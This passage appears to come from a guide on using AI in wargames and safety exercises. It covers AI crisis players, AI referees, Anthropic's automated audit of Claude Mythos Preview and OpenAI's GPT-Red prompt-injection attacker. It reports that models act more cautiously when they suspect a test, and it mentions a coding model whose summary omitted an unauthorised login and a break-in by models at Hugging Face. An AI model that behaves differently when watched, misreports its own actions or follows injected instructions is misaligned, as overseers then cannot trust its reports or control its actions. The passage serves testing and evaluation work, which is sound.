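The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly reacted to China's moves and tried to calm things down. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that it also proposed plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering propaganda, which the people had not considered. The human players said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if someone had suggested them. But GPT-4 ignored some direct questions and kept its original priorities while the people changed theirs.

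China backed down in the game against the human committee but attacked two Taiwanese island groups in the game against GPT-4. This difference doesn't show that the human committee's strategy was better, because each committee played only once, Americans played China, and the China team heard some of the human committee's discussions.

The university's second game, in November 2025, used ChatGPT to play Russia against 15 military representatives from NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the AI kept up a coherent strategy over several turns and created dilemmas that divided the allies. The players and four Russia experts who reviewed the AI's behaviour found it too logical and measured, with none of the sudden, personal risk-taking they associate with the Kremlin. The organisers' instructions penalised escalation, which probably contributed to this.

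ChatGPT also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell there. Its explanations usually described what a move achieved but not why it was better than the alternatives, which is a serious weakness in a game whose main product is the players' reasoning.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with graduate students in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Other students might also have disagreed with this group, but the result gives little support for using AI players to predict how people will respond once a crisis develops.

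Researchers disagree on whether AI players are too cautious or too aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites earlier research in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, the opposite of what happened at George Mason.

### A thousand games with the same bias

The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI play both sides of a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players avoided war, even when one side was given extra nuclear weapons. When that side was instead told to settle the dispute on its own terms, it used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the stated goal explains why their first results differed from other researchers'.

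The brief for a release game can have the same effect. In the invented three-hour game, the rival's brief includes the goal of publishing its model's weights first. An AI playing the rival may race because of that instruction. The company could rerun the game without the stated goal to see whether the race still happens.

League and Dawson compare running one model many times to weighing meat while the butcher's thumb is on the scale. Repeating the measurement makes it more precise but does not remove the thumb. The typical error in an estimate from repeated games is

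√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the chance that the players produce a particular outcome, n is the number of games, and the bias is the difference between p and the real chance. More games shrink only the second part.

Suppose the hospital software supplier has a 40% chance of signing with a rival, but AI players make it sign 70% of the time. The estimate of that chance would typically be off by 33 percentage points after ten AI games and still by 30 points after 1,000. With ten groups of people who behaved like the real supplier, it would typically be off by only 15 points. Employees playing the supplier will have biases too, but the company cannot assume that 1,000 AI games are better evidence than ten human ones.

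Finding the bias requires comparing AI players with people or with real events. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) planned 3,840 games about Greenland across eight models but had no human players for comparison, and recommends adding them. A company could test AI players on its own past disputes with customers. It should choose disputes that nobody has written about publicly, because a model may repeat history it has read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier.

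Running a game many times is still useful for exploring what might happen. If the supplier leaves in one game out of 500 because its insurer objects to AI-written code, someone can phone the supplier and ask about its insurance. That reason is worth checking even if the one-in-500 figure is no guide to how likely this is.

### An AI referee

Adjudication takes up much of the time in a matrix game, so a fast AI referee could leave room for more turns. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistent such referees are, using an exercise about the aftermath of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. For each action, the referee set a target that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein had AI referees rule again on 378 actions, keeping the dice rolls the same.

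When an AI referee freely set the target for a dice roll, running it again changed whether the action succeeded in 14% to 16% of cases. When it started from a target in the rulebook and could only adjust the odds, the result changed in 3% to 6% of cases. In the invented three-hour game, dice settled 14 actions. If an AI referee had set those targets freely and the same rate applied, a second run would change about two of the results.

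Changes to individual results may not show in the total number of successes. A panel of four AI referees reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 results, but the total number of successes rose by only 8. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and most of the AI referees changed how often it appeared.

Consistent rulings can still be wrong. Epstein's rulebook based the target on the player's own estimate of success, so an overconfident player got better odds. The players also followed a script and could not react to a changed result, whereas in a live game one reversal could affect every later turn.

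A facilitator could ask an AI referee to judge each important action several times and mark any whose result changes. The group would then know which parts of the story depend on the referee. Human facilitators are also inconsistent, but they can't judge the same action ten times without remembering their first answer.

### Anthropic's automated audit

In a red-team session, an AI investigator can produce the situations that human testers would otherwise act out. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started with about 1,150 scenario descriptions. The investigator turned each one into a test by writing the model's instructions, playing the user and inventing tool results. It could also go back and try a different approach, so one session might contain dozens of conversations.

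A judge model then read each session and scored it on several dozen criteria, including deception, reckless use of tools and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic ran the set twice, for 2,300 sessions in total. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was both investigator and judge in the first run, and Mythos Preview itself filled both roles in the second.

Mythos Preview was far better as the investigator, drawing out more surprising and worrying behaviour in more realistic situations. This is a good reason to update the investigator before testing a new model, since a weak one could make the model look safer than it is.

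Anthropic found no sign that the model was lenient when judging itself. The two sets produced different individual findings but agreed on the overall trends when Anthropic compared models. No measure showed Mythos Preview as significantly worse than an older model in one set and significantly better in the other.

Both investigators came from Anthropic, so they could miss the same problems. Anthropic partly addressed this with Petri, a smaller public version of the audit. In that test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI investigated an early version of Mythos Preview, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored it. That version ranked at or near the top on safety compared with other developers' models.

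Judges can agree with each other and still fail to recognise harm. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) used automated scoring but acknowledges that human evaluation would have been better, and that for some goals only a specialist can tell whether an answer is really harmful. Similarly, when Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, it called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

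The audit also shared the 24-hour review's weakness on very long tasks, which more short sessions would not have solved.

### When the model suspects a test

Anthropic looked for unexpressed suspicions in Mythos Preview with a tool that translates the network's internal activity into text. This tool produced the earlier figure of about 29% of transcripts, which counts each conversation separately. In records of staff using the model for coding, signs of suspicion appeared in only seven of about 2,700 replies. The tool's results are uncertain evidence because a second method of detecting suspicion agreed with them only weakly.

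Anthropic then suppressed the suspicion inside an early version of the model. Bad behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception and attempts to gain power changed little, and the model still behaved better than Opus 4.6. The audit therefore probably made the model look somewhat safer than it was, but its results still had some value.

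A single sentence telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the models were being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell for every model.

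The sentence also changed which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of winning had the largest effect for 17 models, while with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12. A company that saw only the second set of answers would misjudge both how readily the models would start a war and what might lead them to do so.

A model's recognition that it is in a test can affect games as well as audits. If an AI player's brief mentions a safety exercise, the player may become more cautious than the rival or criminal it represents. The organiser can run the game with and without that mention and compare the moves. Removing it may not be enough, though, because a model can also recognise an artificial situation from other details.

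### Human and automated attackers

OpenAI has compared human and AI attackers against the same model, GPT-5.1. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people hid malicious instructions in material that an AI model would read. An ordinary model, GPT-5.5, did about as well as the human attackers with one attempt and no practice on the target. It did better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained specifically for this work, succeeded in far more scenarios than the people did.

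Saved attacks can also go out of date. When OpenAI replayed the competition's human attacks against the newer GPT-5.6, none of them worked. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks, succeeded less than 4% of the time in similar scenarios. That rate may make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is, because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train it.

People chose the scenarios and the attackers' goals, so the comparison doesn't show that AI can replace a human red team. Wallace and colleagues note that people may find new situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

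Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's large training runs for its main models, so a company can't build a similar attacker over a weekend. A company that doesn't already have one can give an ordinary model repeated access to the target and have people suggest new directions when its attacks stop working.

### Dividing the work before Monday

In the invented weekend case, the company could divide the work like this:

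| Part of the exercise | What AI can do | What people still need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Draft briefs and several versions of each inject | Check every fact about the company and its partners |
| Playing | Suggest moves for a rival or a criminal group | Play the staff who would be on duty |
| Adjudication | Judge important actions several times | Settle technical facts and explain the final ruling |
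| Attacking the model | Try thousands of variations overnight | Choose the worst outcomes and look for new kinds of failure |
| Reading the results | Sort the records and flag suspicious ones | Read the flagged records and a random sample of the rest |

The random sample matters because the judge model may miss a kind of failure completely. If people read 100 of the records it passed and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the others could still contain failures. People also need to read the original records, because a summary could leave out the unauthorised login, just as the coding model did.

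The company should keep AI out of any role whose purpose is to test a person. If an exercise is meant to show how quickly the deputy head of security can revoke a partner's access, she has to do it herself. An AI player can reply instantly that it has revoked access, even if the real company has no way to do so.

The page that goes to the chief executive should also say which roles AI systems played. A claim such as "The hospital supplier would accept a two-week delay" is useful if it comes from someone who has run hospital software, but if an AI player made it, someone should phone the supplier to check.
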